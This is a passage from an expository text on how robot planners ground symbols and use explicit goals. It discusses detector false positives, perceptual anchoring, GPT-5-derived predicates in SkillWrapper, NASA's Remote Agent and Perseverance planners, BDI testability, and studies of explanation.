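A footnote by Harnad makes most of this less pressing for someone inspecting a robot. He wrote that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for theories of the mind, and a machine that performs well doesn't need symbols with intrinsic meaning, though he expected grounding to improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. The operator only needs the robot's memory to contain At(parcel, room2) exactly when the parcel is in room 2, and people can measure how often that holds.

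### False success with a 98% accurate detector

Suppose a detector sets At(parcel, room2) to true or false using images from a ceiling camera in room 2. The robot checks the goal before every action. The planner has no other information about the room, so it stops when the detector's output matches the goal, even if the parcel is not in room 2.

Let the detector be wrong 2% of the time in each direction, with independent errors. The delivery takes five actions, so the robot checks the goal five times while the parcel is still somewhere else. The chance that at least one of these checks comes out wrongly positive is

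$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

The robot therefore stops too early on almost one delivery in ten, and each time its log records the goal as satisfied. If the detector instead misses a parcel that has arrived, the robot checks again and perhaps wastes a move. False positives matter far more here because the robot stops at the first positive but carries on after a negative. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the detector's errors are false positives.

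Requiring two positive images at every check would cut the early stops to about 0.2%, but only if the errors are independent. If room 2 contains a cardboard box that looks like the parcel, the second image shows the same box, and the robot never leaves room 3. A plan checker can't catch this error because it uses the same symbols. The detector is wrong even though nothing has tampered with it, unlike the scanner that the robot with the copied barcode tampered with.

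### How Shakey turned pictures into facts

The Stanford group faced this problem with Shakey, the robot that used STRIPS as its planner. The planner needed a list of facts, but Shakey's television camera delivered pictures of at most 240 by 240 points in 32 shades of grey (Raphael, 1970, *Research and Applications*).

Shakey's original vision program looked for line segments, interpreted them with a decision tree, and added the resulting facts to the robot's model. The tree's structure reflected what the programmers knew about the constraints and relations in Shakey's surroundings. A person could read the facts in the model, but would have had to work out the assumptions behind them from the tree. The program also ignored everything already in the model, so it couldn't check a new sighting against an earlier one.

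For the next version, the group wanted to detect regions instead of lines and replace the tree with a search procedure. The constraints, such as which kinds of region may border each other, would then be in an explicit description that people could easily modify. STRIPS had already done much the same for actions. Shakey would also sight known landmarks to correct its record of its own position, so even At(robot, room3) would depend partly on the camera. When Raphael wrote, the robot was out of use during a change of computers, and the new vision system had not yet run on it.

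### Anchoring a symbol to a gas bottle

Later roboticists studied the link between symbol and object under the name *anchoring*. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, define it as linking the symbol for a physical object to the percepts (sensor data) that come from that object, and maintaining that link over time. They note that any robot with a symbolic component must do this somehow, but found no systematic study of it. Mininger (2019) explains that anchoring is hard because an agent needs stable, complete, noise-free knowledge but gets noisy, incomplete sensor data.

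*A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring* (Coradeschi and Loutfi) describes a framework in which an *anchor* is a record containing a symbol, the sensor data for one object, and the best current estimate of the object's properties. A separate *predicate grounding relation* links predicates to measured values. In *Learning from Implicit Information in Natural Language Instructions for Robotic Manipulations* (2019), for example, a certain peak in an object's colour histogram counts as "red".

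In Coradeschi and Loutfi's example, a robot patrols a corridor and gives each rubbish bin it finds an arbitrary name, such as Gar-36. The name is hardly more meaningful than G0034, but the robot still works because the anchor ties the symbol to the bin, whatever the name is. If somebody takes a bin away, its anchor loses "life" each time the robot should see the bin but doesn't. The missing bin stays in the robot's model until no life is left and the robot deletes the anchor.

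Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, in *Have another look*, studied cases where the link between a symbol and an object is in doubt. Their examples come from a project on finding dangerous gas bottles in burnt buildings. If the goal specifies a green bottle with a mark on it, and the robot sees two green bottles with no mark visible, both are partial matches. The planner then makes a new plan to look at them from other positions until it can tell which one has the mark. If two bottles match completely and the order was for one particular bottle, looking again doesn't help, and somebody has to make the description more precise.

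These methods work only if the robot has a sign that something is unclear. If it mistakes a reflection for the mark, it may find one complete match, which Broxvall and colleagues classify as the ideal case, and go to the wrong bottle. They acknowledge that misleading percepts can also lead the robot to misclassify its situation.

### Deriving predicates from what a robot can do

In all these systems, somebody had to decide which predicates the robot needed. George Konidaris and colleagues instead derived the symbols from the robot's skills. To string skills together, a planner needs to know the situations in which each skill works and the situations it can lead to, so those two sets of situations can serve as the predicates. The parcel robot might learn a predicate that is true whenever Take would succeed. It would be false for a parcel wedged under a shelf, even though nobody had thought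 of a predicate for "wedged".

Such predicates are hard to read. As Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, point out, people often had to look through the states that triggered a classifier to find out what it stood for. Their own system, on which Konidaris also worked, uses GPT-5, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, to invent predicates with names. It starts with no predicates and no operators:

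1. The robot tries out sequences of its skills and records images before and after each attempt, and whether the attempt succeeded.
2. The program looks for a success and a failure of the same skill that its current predicates can't tell apart.
3. GPT-5 proposes a predicate that would separate the two, with a name and a one-sentence meaning, and judges from the images where it is true.
4. The program keeps the predicate if it helps explain the whole record. To learn operators, it groups attempts that changed the same predicates and takes whatever was true before all of them as the preconditions.

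In a simulated kitchen, this produced predicates such as `top_surface_clear`, which is true when nothing rests on an object. Yang and colleagues tested the result on 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and 10 with impossible goals, for which the right answer was to return no plan.

| Method | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates and operators written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
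| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| The simulator's eight built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| A model choosing each action from images, without predicates | 46% | 14% | 20% |

The third row shows that perfect perception doesn't make up for a missing predicate. Its predicates had accurate truth values, taken straight from the simulator, but none of them expressed that an object's top was clear, so the planner kept trying to take objects from the bottom of a stack.

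On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper solved 77% of problems in the settings where it had learned, compared with 67% for the expert's version, and recognised 67% of impossible goals, compared with 47%. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may be better at judging predicates that it worded itself. There were only five problems of each kind and three runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking. It matters more that SkillWrapper returned a plan in a third of the cases where the goal couldn't be achieved.

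### Measuring where GPT-5 drew the line

Yang and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgements against the images by hand. GPT-5 was right 86.7% of the time for the arm and 98.5% for a second, two-armed robot. For the arm, it judged four of the six predicates correctly in every scene, but `gripper_empty` and `holding` in only 60%. Errors on these two predicates caused all the planning failures, and the errors all involved one object, a sponge that may have been too close in colour to the background. On the two-armed robot, most failures came from `Coated`, which is true when a knife has peanut butter on it. If GPT-5 wrongly judges a clean knife to be coated, the planner can go straight to spreading.

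Small errors add up because a planner needs the whole description. The arm's six predicates give 11 facts about its objects. If each were 98% reliable and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right only 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues note that one wrong fact can ruin a plan. They also prove that the learned model converges on a correct one as the robot gathers data, but the proof assumes that GPT-5 labels the images correctly.

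Accuracy also varied with camera position and lighting. In further tests with the arm, `holding` was right in every scene from one camera position and in 80% from a more distant one. On the two-armed robot, accuracy for whether a utensil was in a container fell from 100% to 73% in heavy shadow. Each condition had only five arrangements of the scene, and even five correct out of five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 45%. The accuracy figures also don't separate false positives from false negatives, so they can't be used to estimate false successes.

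To reduce errors, *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) asks a vision-language model about each predicate in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But all five questions concern the same image, and if a cabinet door hides the cup, rewording the question won't reveal it. So the system also asks the model whether the view is good enough, and the robot moves if it isn't. This works as long as the model correctly identifies inadequate views.

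Other systems rely less on words. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) lets a person give the goal as a picture, which a learned classifier turns into a string of ones and zeros. The planner then searches for actions that lead to the same string. It treats scenes with the same string as identical, so if no learned predicate distinguishes room 2 from room 3, the planner will accept either one. *ExoPredicator* (2025) has a language model propose predicates and keeps the set that best helps the planner find plans like those in successful demonstrations. A predicate can help the planner do this without matching the concept its name suggests.

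Renaming `holding` to G0034, as in McDermott's test, makes no difference to a hand-written detector, but it would matter to a model like GPT-5, which judges a predicate from its wording and would have no basis for judging without it. The name then affects what the robot does, but that doesn't make the name accurate. SkillWrapper defines `cooked` as having a browned surface or grill marks and not being raw or pink. Readers can see from this definition that a burger browned on the outside and raw in the middle might pass, but they can't tell how brown the surface must be for GPT-5 to count it as browned.

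A hand-written test makes mistakes that are easier to predict. An engineer who reads the colour range for "red" in the code can tell that the detector will accept a red poster and miss a red parcel in a dark corner, so it's a poor test of redness. A learned test copes with far more objects and rooms, and a newer model than GPT-5 may well recognise the sponge, but people have to experiment to find out what it accepts and rejects. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly reports the parcel in room 2 less than 1% of the time, they would need to run it on about 300 varied scenes without the parcel and get no false reports. If they move the camera or update the model, they have to repeat the tests, even though At(parcel, room2) is unchanged.

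## What happened when NASA gave spacecraft goals instead of command sequences?

Operators usually control a spacecraft by sending it a list of commands to run at set times. They check the list against the operating rules beforehand, and the spacecraft works through it with no record of what any command is for. In May 1999, NASA tried sending goals instead. For parts of one week, an AI program called Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test new technology. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the only two goals in the program's orders: spend an hour a day on orbit determination (working out the probe's own path), and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

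### Following one goal through Remote Agent

Deep Space 1 worked out its path by photographing asteroids. In Remote Agent, the goal of doing this passed through four programs.

| Program | What it does with the goal |
|---|---|
| Mission manager | Stores the goals for the whole mission, selects those for the next few days and passes them to the planner. |
| Planner | Finds in its model that orbit determination requires pictures of asteroids. It gets a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software and schedules the pictures. The camera has to point at each asteroid, so it also schedules turns. |
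| Executive | Breaks "take navigation images" into single commands to the camera, and checks that the camera stays on throughout. |
| Livingstone (diagnosis) | Receives a copy of each command and predicts what the sensors should read if the command works. If they read something else, it looks for the most likely failure. |

Unlike STRIPS, Remote Agent's planner gives every action and every state a start and an end, and its model specifies how they must fit together. For example, the ion engine must be on standby immediately before and after it thrusts, and the probe must point in one direction throughout the thrust. Thrusting also uses 2,416 watts, which the planner counts against what the solar panels can supply. A plan had 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on the probe's 20 MHz processor.

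For the executive, a goal is a state to maintain for a certain time, such as a device being on from time x to time y. Unlike the AgentSpeak parcel robot, the executive checks that the state still holds, and it turns the device on again if it goes off during that period.

Suppose the executive turns the camera on, but the switch sensor still reads "off". If another sensor shows that current is flowing, Livingstone can infer that the switch sensor is probably broken and the camera is fine. If there is no current, the switch may have failed, and Livingstone suggests the easiest repair, perhaps sending the command again. The plan normally has enough slack to continue during the repair. If every repair fails, the executive abandons the plan, puts the probe on standby and requests a new plan that accounts for the broken camera. It can discard the old plan safely because the mission manager still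 has the goals.

### Testing a program that writes its own sequences

People can read a command sequence before sending it to a spacecraft, but Remote Agent's planner wrote its sequences on board, so the team had to test the planner. They started with the scenarios they expected in flight and varied the goals, the timing of faults and the responses of the spacecraft's other software.

Most of these tests ran on cheap simulators. The team ran 269 tests of the planner on workstations and more than 300 tests on simplified flight computers, and repeated both sets for six software releases. On one of the testbeds with real flight hardware, they managed only 10 tests in four weeks.

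Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner. Of those 233, fewer than 10% concerned the planner's search engine and about 45% its model of the spacecraft. Bernard and colleagues found it helpful that the models were explicit, but small changes still took laborious analysis. Different parts of a model could rest on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down.

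A more worrying problem appeared in the last months before the flight. The planner worked correctly but sometimes couldn't find a plan in the time allowed. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the testers had assumed the probe needed at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The project had also replaced a six-day experiment with a two-day one, partly to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The shorter schedule had little slack, so the planner had to undo choices and try again more often.

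The automatic test generator had missed some of these cases because it covered only pairs of parameter values. One failure required a particular combination of how long the engine took to start, how soon the next session of asteroid pictures began, and how long the probe took to turn to the first asteroid. Bylander's results had already implied that no planner could be fast on every problem. On this mission, a change of timetable made an easy problem slow to solve, although the kinds of goal were the same.

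The probe might need a new plan at any second of the two days, so there were 172,800 possible starting times. The team worked out by hand 25 moments at which the plan's structure would change, then ran 88 tests at and around them. They found two more bugs and learned that the planner would fail to find a plan from about 0.5% of starting times, so they prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened.

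By then, fixing a bug was risky, because any change to the software could introduce another and there was little time to retest. From January 1999, a review board considered 66 proposed changes and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. The team often left a known bug in place and designed the experiment to avoid it.

### The flight

On 6 May 1999, before Remote Agent started, a fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project needed another week to prepare for the asteroid, which left only the week of 17 May for Remote Agent. The managers agreed to skip a 12-hour warm-up, in which the probe would have executed a plan made on the ground, and go straight to the two-day experiment.

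Remote Agent's planner began its first plan on Monday 17 May. The team soon noticed, from a display that plotted search depth against the number of possibilities tried, that the planner was backtracking much more than it had in a ground rehearsal the day before, when it had supposedly solved the same problem.

The plan was correct. The team later traced the difference to the navigation software's file of asteroid targets, which supplied the planner's detailed goals for pictures. The file on the probe differed from the one on the ground. Rereading the two goals in the probe's orders would not have revealed this, because another program supplied the subgoals that differed. The planner's inputs were explicit, so anyone could have compared the two files, but the team looked for a difference only after seeing an unfamiliar search.

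Bernard and colleagues present the episode as evidence that the planner could handle last-minute changes to its goals. They also admit that their own discomfort was a "surprising mirror" of critics' objections to autonomy.

The experiment then went as intended for the rest of the day. The team simulated a failure in which the camera's switch was stuck on. Remote Agent tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that left it on. The probe turned to its asteroids, photographed them and started its ion engine.

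Around 7 on Tuesday morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off. The probe was in no apparent danger, and telemetry showed that Remote Agent was still running but had stopped executing its plan. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather more information, then ended the experiment. They estimated that Remote Agent had met 70% of its objectives.

### The bug in the executive

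By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had found the cause. Two threads, parts of the executive that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal from the other. This *deadlock* came from a *race condition*, an error that appears only when the threads' steps happen in a particular order.

In a typical case, one thread checks for a signal, finds none and prepares to wait. If the signal arrives between the check and the wait, the thread misses it and may wait forever. Programmers prevent this with a *critical section*, a stretch of code during which other threads can't interfere. The executive was missing a critical section it needed, but the same race between threads had occurred thousands of times on the ground without causing a deadlock.

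Ordinary testing tries some of the orders in which threads can take their turns, whereas a *model checker* explores all the possible orders in a simplified model of the program. Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix had used the model checker SPIN on part of the executive before the flight. They found five concurrency errors, including one of the same kind as the flight bug, but the flight bug itself was in a neighbouring part that they had not analysed. Bernard and colleagues, whose own tests had concentrated on the models, concluded that future teams should formally verify the reasoning engines, since other missions could reuse them with new models.

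The team wrote a correction, but the project managers decided not to install it because it had not been tested enough. They accepted a new six-hour experiment instead, which the team designed and tested overnight in about 10 hours. The explicit goals probably helped here, because a new experiment required a new file of goals rather than a new control program. But Bernard and colleagues described writing that file as a "black art", and only one or two people on the team could do it. The goals were easy to state in English, but mission planners could not yet edit them without help.

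The six-hour experiment ran on Friday 21 May, with the bug still in the software. The deadlock didn't recur, but a different problem appeared when Remote Agent tried to start the ion engine. A message about the engine's state was lost between the probe's main software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent had a false belief about the engine. Nayak and colleagues think Remote Agent was right to stop the start-up sequence, since it had no confirmation that the engine had responded. Sending such messages repeatedly would have prevented the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment. The mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

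The team reports that Remote Agent achieved 100% of its objectives, which were to demonstrate capabilities such as making a plan on board, rejecting a goal that couldn't be achieved, and planning again after a failure. Remote Agent did demonstrate these capabilities, but it also had two unplanned software problems in about two days of operation, so the flight is much weaker evidence of its reliability than of its capabilities.

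Neither problem came from the goals or the planner's model. A plan checker would have accepted the plan that deadlocked, because the fault was in the code that executed it. The explicit plan still made the problem easier to find. The team could see from it when the engine should have stopped, and they used the telemetry to rule out a deliberate change of plan or a single missing command. Their display of the plan's progress, however, hadn't been designed to handle missing telemetry and sometimes showed the wrong state of execution.

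### From a satellite to a Mars rover

Remote Agent was an experiment, but the next planner, CASPER, went into regular use. It ran on NASA's Earth Observing One satellite for over 12 years between 2003 and 2017, according to Reich and Chien (2025) in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*. If the satellite's software detected an event such as a volcanic eruption in an image, CASPER could schedule another observation. CASPER's developers tested it mainly on expected scenarios, with extreme and random variations. Reich and Chien considered this testing insufficient for a Mars rover, whose surroundings and activities are less predictable than a satellite's.

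For more than two years after the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, its operators used the traditional method of scheduling its activities, naps and heating at fixed times, with generous margins. If a drive took less time than expected, the rover waited for the next item on the list. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of an earlier rover, Curiosity, in which activities took on average 28% less time than allotted. Such waiting drains a rover's energy, because the rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake.

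On 5 October 2023, the Perseverance mission switched to a program called On Board Planner. Operators now send the rover a list of activities, with priorities, permitted times, resource limits and conditions on their order. For example, they might ask for a picture between 11:00 and 14:00, after the rover has finished its drive. These are tasks rather than goals that describe a desired state, so the planner has less freedom than Remote Agent's did. It decides when to run each activity, checks whether there are enough resources, and adds the necessary heating and wake-ups, but it can't invent a scientific activity. Choosing the route for a drive is a separate job, which a vision-capable AI first did in December 2025, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

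### Scheduling without second thoughts

Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, describe the planner as a priority-first scheduler that doesn't backtrack. It schedules the most important activity at a time that satisfies the constraints, then moves on to the next activity without revisiting the earlier choice.

This can exclude an activity unnecessarily. Suppose the rover could take a high-priority panorama at 10:00 or at noon, while a lower-priority measurement is possible only at 10:00. If the planner schedules the panorama for 10:00, it leaves out the measurement, although both would fit if the panorama were at noon. Operators can avoid this by restricting the panorama to noon or giving the measurement a higher priority, but they have to anticipate the conflict.

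The advantage of this design is speed. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 MHz, and the planner shares it with software that keeps the rover safe. Reich and Chien estimate that the design keeps each scheduling run to 30 seconds, and they give 60 seconds as a firmer upper estimate. The team also proved that the algorithm always terminates. Remote Agent's more ambitious search took up to 90 minutes on an older computer and sometimes ran out of time during testing.

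Another, simpler program adjusts the schedule every second. If a drive finishes early, the program can bring the next activity forward, or the rover can go to sleep sooner. If the drive runs late, the program can delay the next activity. When an activity fails or the delay becomes too long, the planner makes a new schedule.

The planner also adjusts heating to actual temperatures. Motors and instruments must be warm before the rover uses them, and operators used to plan heating for a colder day than usual. The planner can start heating later if the day is warm, which saves energy. This has also improved some of the science, because fixed schedules often left an instrument called SHERLOC warmer than was ideal for its measurements.

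With flexible times, operators have to state some requirements that a fixed timetable used to enforce. For example, an activity that overruns may push a later drive past its latest permitted start. Fixed times included a margin against this, but now an operator who wants to protect the drive has to set a cutoff for the earlier activity.

### What does "not scheduled" mean?

Parjan and Gaines report that the tests for the first release covered 154 requirements. Many of these requirements concerned conditions that linked one activity to another, and small differences in these conditions mattered.

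In one test, activity C required activity A to succeed and activity B to finish. A test engineer made A fail, so the planner removed C from the schedule. The next activity, D, still ran because its condition was that C had either finished or not been scheduled. If D had required C to finish, D would have been lost too, and possibly everything that depended on it. An operator therefore has to decide whether D needs the result of C or only has to come after it.

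The planner also treats a condition as false if it refers to an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the last two, even if the condition is that the activity has *not* been scheduled. Most people would expect "X has not been scheduled" to be true if X doesn't exist, so a person who reads only the plan file could predict the wrong behaviour. The rule may be a sensible precaution against mistyped names.

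The tests revealed 57 anomalies, and several of the most serious involved heating. The planner had to monitor temperatures, look up how long each part took to warm, and hand over control of the heaters when the main computer went to sleep. The team fixed some anomalies in the software and dealt with others by giving operators an additional rule.

The Perseverance team had a great advantage over the Remote Agent team because their rover had already been working on Mars for about 500 *sols* (Martian days) when the main test campaign began. They could convert real plans into the new format and test the planner on them. In mid-2023, they also tested the planner's basic functions on the rover in three short trials. Over 150 staff had completed training before the planner took over.

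### How much has the planner helped?

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that On Board Planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025. It had run 11,864 activities requested by users, including drives totalling 17.4 km. No fault had forced operators to return to the old method, although they did so during a solar conjunction in late 2023, when the Sun was between Earth and Mars. By December 2025, the totals were over 400 plans and 700 sols, according to an October 2026 conference talk with the same title (Chien, 2026). The rover was revising its schedule about 16 times a day.

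This is much stronger evidence of reliability than Remote Agent's two days, but for a narrower task, since people still choose the activities and set their priorities. For example, the planner was in control when Perseverance collected a rock sample that may preserve signs of ancient life, but scientists had selected the rock.

The benefit is harder to measure. In the first release, the planner could save energy for later sols, but about 20% of the savings were lost because of limits on the battery's charge. The second release can use spare energy on the same sol for activities that operators have marked as optional. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of these activities succeeded and that they added about 7.7% to the regular ones. That figure doesn't include the time the campaign saves if the rover finishes a sol with more energy, since it may not need to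 use a later sol to recharge.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) reported a paper's finding that the software had raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, also report a significant fall in idle time. Any estimate of the gain depends on assumptions about what the rover would have done with fixed sequences, because there is no second Perseverance using them in the same place. But a gain of this size is plausible, given how much time and energy Curiosity had left unused.

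### Features the team left out

The planner could have been more efficient. It takes time to compute a new schedule, so an activity set to start immediately may already be late when the schedule is ready. The planner therefore reserves a *commit window*, a short period in which it can't schedule new activities to start. The window must be long enough for the planner to finish, but any extra length wastes time.

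The team developed a model to predict how long each scheduling run would take, so that the planner could adjust the window, but then decided not to use the model. Chien explains that the gain was too small to justify complicating the flight software and testing the addition. The flown version has a fixed window, and the simpler program that moves activities forward recovers some of the lost time.

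Backtracking would also have required more computation, and the team chose algorithms partly based on how much testing they expected each to need. On a rover that cost billions of dollars, a somewhat worse schedule was preferable to a planner that might run too long or behave in ways nobody had tested.

### Why wasn't my activity scheduled?

If a scheduler puts an activity at the wrong time, a person can see the mistake and often guess which constraint is missing. It is harder to explain why an activity was left out. In the earlier example, the schedule shows the panorama at 10:00 but not the measurement. The measurement might have been left out because it conflicted with the panorama, because there was too little energy, because an instrument couldn't warm up in time, or because a condition on an activity wasn't met.

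Operators on Earth had this problem before the On Board Planner was in use. Yelamanchili, Guduri and colleagues (2021) describe a ground-based automatic scheduler that was planning the rover's sleep and heating by March 2021. To explain its schedules, they mention a tool called Crosscheck, which displays the schedule, identifies the constraints that kept an activity out and suggests which ones to relax. The constraints were already explicit, but without Crosscheck a person would have had to work out how they interacted with every earlier scheduling choice.

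Engineers also have to reconstruct the Mars planner's decisions from limited data. The rover may make 5 to 55 schedules in a sol, and sending a full record of every search would take up too much of its radio link, so it sends a summary of the schedule with its initial and final conditions. A diagnostic program on Earth, `test_gen`, runs the same scheduling code from the same initial conditions and records every step. An engineer can use that record to find the step at which the planner gave the measurement's only available time to the panorama.

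## Does an explicit goal help people predict, explain and check behaviour?

Perseverance's planner makes each schedule all at once, so engineers can replay it. A BDI agent can switch to a different plan whenever an action fails, so its behaviour may be hard to predict even for someone who has read all its goals and plans.

### How many ways can one delivery go?

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) measures part of this difficulty by counting the paths through a BDI program, where a path is a complete sequence of actions that each succeed or fail. The agent handles failure in the usual BDI way and never retries a failed plan.

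A version of the parcel errand shows how the paths multiply. The robot is in room 1 and can deliver the parcel in its gripper or on a trolley. In both plans, the robot picks up or loads the parcel, gets to room 2, and puts down or unloads the parcel. Getting to room 2 is a subgoal with two one-action plans, going through the connecting door or going through the hall.

The subgoal alone has six paths. The robot can succeed in four ways (door, hall, hall after the door fails, door after the hall fails) and fail in two (door then hall, hall then door).

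The gripper plan therefore succeeds in 4 ways. It fails in 7: the robot can't pick up the parcel (1 way), can't get to room 2 (2 ways), or gets there in one of 4 ways and then can't put the parcel down. The trolley plan has the same numbers, so the whole delivery succeeds in

$$2 \times 4 + 2 \times 7 \times 4 = 64$$

ways. The first term counts runs in which the robot's first plan works, and the second counts runs in which that plan fails and the other one works. The delivery fails in 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 ways, which makes 162 paths in total. Without failure handling there would be 14. Winikoff and Cranefield ran a program with this structure on JACK, a widely used BDI platform, and got the same 162 paths.

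For comparison, they worked out the largest possible number of paths in an ordinary program with if/else choices and no loops. With eight actions, as in the delivery program, the maximum is 18. The gap is much wider for a program with 62 actions, arranged in three levels of goals with two plans for each goal and two subgoals in each plan above the lowest level:

| Program with 62 actions | Successful paths | Failed paths |
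|---|---|---|
| BDI without failure handling | 128 | 614 |
| BDI with failure handling | 6.3 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Ordinary program | At most 7 billion in total | |

Nobody could run 7 billion tests either, but few ordinary programs have close to the maximum number of paths. Among all programs with seven statements, the maximum is 12 and the average is 4.4.

Most of these paths contain unrealistically many failures, but excluding them still leaves too many paths. For a larger program with 363 actions, Winikoff and Cranefield counted only the paths on which at most 10% of actions fail, and about 10⁴⁸ successful ones remained.

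Real programs are also less regular than these examples. The one industrial program available for analysis, a workflow system at the car maker Daimler, had 57 goals. Even if each of its lowest-level plans contained only one action, it would have 294,912 successful paths without failure handling and almost a trillion with it. Its developers had reported trouble setting the plans' conditions so that the program behaved correctly in all ten of their test scenarios.

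### Does anyone need to test every path?

Software testers often accept a weaker standard. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) repeated the analysis for one called *all edges*, which requires the tests to take every branch in the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. The 62-action program then needs only 141 tests, which is feasible. Turning off failure handling doesn't reduce the number much.

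BDI programs also look less unusual by this standard. An ordinary program of the same size needs at most 62 tests, or 122 if one of its statements handles exceptions (errors that interrupt its normal flow). Winikoff compared BDI programs with ordinary programs that had a realistic share of such statements, and the BDI program needed more tests at three of the four sizes and fewer at the other.

The weaker standard can miss failures that depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the trolley gets stuck in the connecting door, and the robot gives up on the trolley plan, takes the parcel in its gripper and heads for the same door. Tests can cover every branch without including this sequence, because one test may use the door with the trolley and another with the gripper. Winikoff and Cranefield had chosen the stricter standard because a plan may behave differently if the agent has already tried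 and abandoned another one.

So 141 tests should be enough to find a plan that is faulty on its own, but they reveal little about how plans interact after a failure. Whichever standard the testers choose, they have to check more than whether the agent achieved its goal. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, a traffic controller achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green.

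### What do people want to know when they ask "why?"

A BDI agent can answer questions about its behaviour from its own records. If someone asks the parcel robot why it is driving to room 1, a short program can report the goal above that step in the robot's stack of plans. Several groups have tested whether people find such answers useful.

In Broekens, Harbers and colleagues' *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, 30 people rated explanations of 11 actions by an agent making pancakes. Ten people saw explanations that gave the goal directly above the action, ten saw the belief that made the action possible, and ten saw what the agent would do next. The goal did slightly better on average, but the best type depended on the action. When people built their own explanations from the agent's goals and beliefs, every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal.

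Explanations that cite a goal did much worse in a more recent study, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) showed 33 people a picture of a robot in a kitchen and described up to six situations in which it did something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot goes to the dishwasher first although the table is closer. Participants rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

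| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The action itself | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| Many of its current beliefs | 3.88 |
| The key facts behind its choice, plus an unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| The key facts behind its choice | 4.38 |

The two studies probably conflict less than they seem to. The user in the kitchen had given the robot its high-level goal, so hearing it again gave her no new information. Broekens and colleagues used the nearest goal above each action, which an onlooker may not have known. They also compared that goal only with other single elements.

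People may also want to know what the agent was trying to optimise. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant that buys them a bus ticket home when they usually walk or cycle. Participants ranked five explanations built from four elements:

- *beliefs*, such as that no bicycle was available
- *desires*, such as to let the user catch the bus
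- *valuings*, such as that the bus is quicker than walking and that speed matters most to the user
- *links*, which connect one step to a later one, such as that the bus journey requires a ticket

Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by about 11. Including a belief multiplied them by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. The favourite explanation combined beliefs and valuings, probably because walking, cycling and taking the bus would all get the user home, so the desire to get home doesn't explain the choice between them. Most people found explanations that gave only one kind of reason too short.

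Links were associated with lower popularity, but only the longest of the five explanations contained one, so its length may have been the cause. Winikoff and Sidorenko note that the 20 trainees in an earlier study, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer's *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, also rarely chose links. All this comes from one imaginary situation, and other choices might call for other kinds of reasons.

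People prefer different explanations, and getting one doesn't necessarily make them more cooperative. In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein found that children sometimes followed a robot's suggestions more often when it didn't explain them.

### When the person and the robot have different models

Often a correct plan puzzles someone because she believes something different about the world. Suppose the robot is in room 1 with the parcel, and the operator watches it go to room 2 through the hall. She knows the goal, and she would accept the hall if it were the quickest route. But she has missed three recent changes to the building:

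| Route to room 2 | Operator's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting door | 1 minute | Locked |
| Hall | 2 minutes | 4 minutes, because of building work |
| Storeroom | 3 minutes | Locked |

Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave the name *model reconciliation* to a way of explaining such plans in 2017. Let $M_R$ be the robot's model, $M_H$ the person's model and $\pi$ a plan that is optimal in $M_R$. An explanation is a set $E$ of corrections, each of which makes $M_H$ agree with $M_R$ on one point, such that

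$$\pi \text{ is optimal in } M_H + E$$

and the program looks for the smallest such set. Here one correction is enough. Once the operator knows that the connecting door is locked, the hall is the quickest route in her model too. The robot doesn't have to mention the storeroom or the building work.

However, the shortest explanation can stop working if the operator learns more. If she notices the building work, the hall takes four minutes in her model and the storeroom three, so the robot's choice puzzles her again. The robot can prevent this by telling her at the start that both the connecting door and the storeroom are locked. Nothing else in the robot's model could then make the hall look like a mistake. The extra detail is useful only if she is likely to keep learning about the building.

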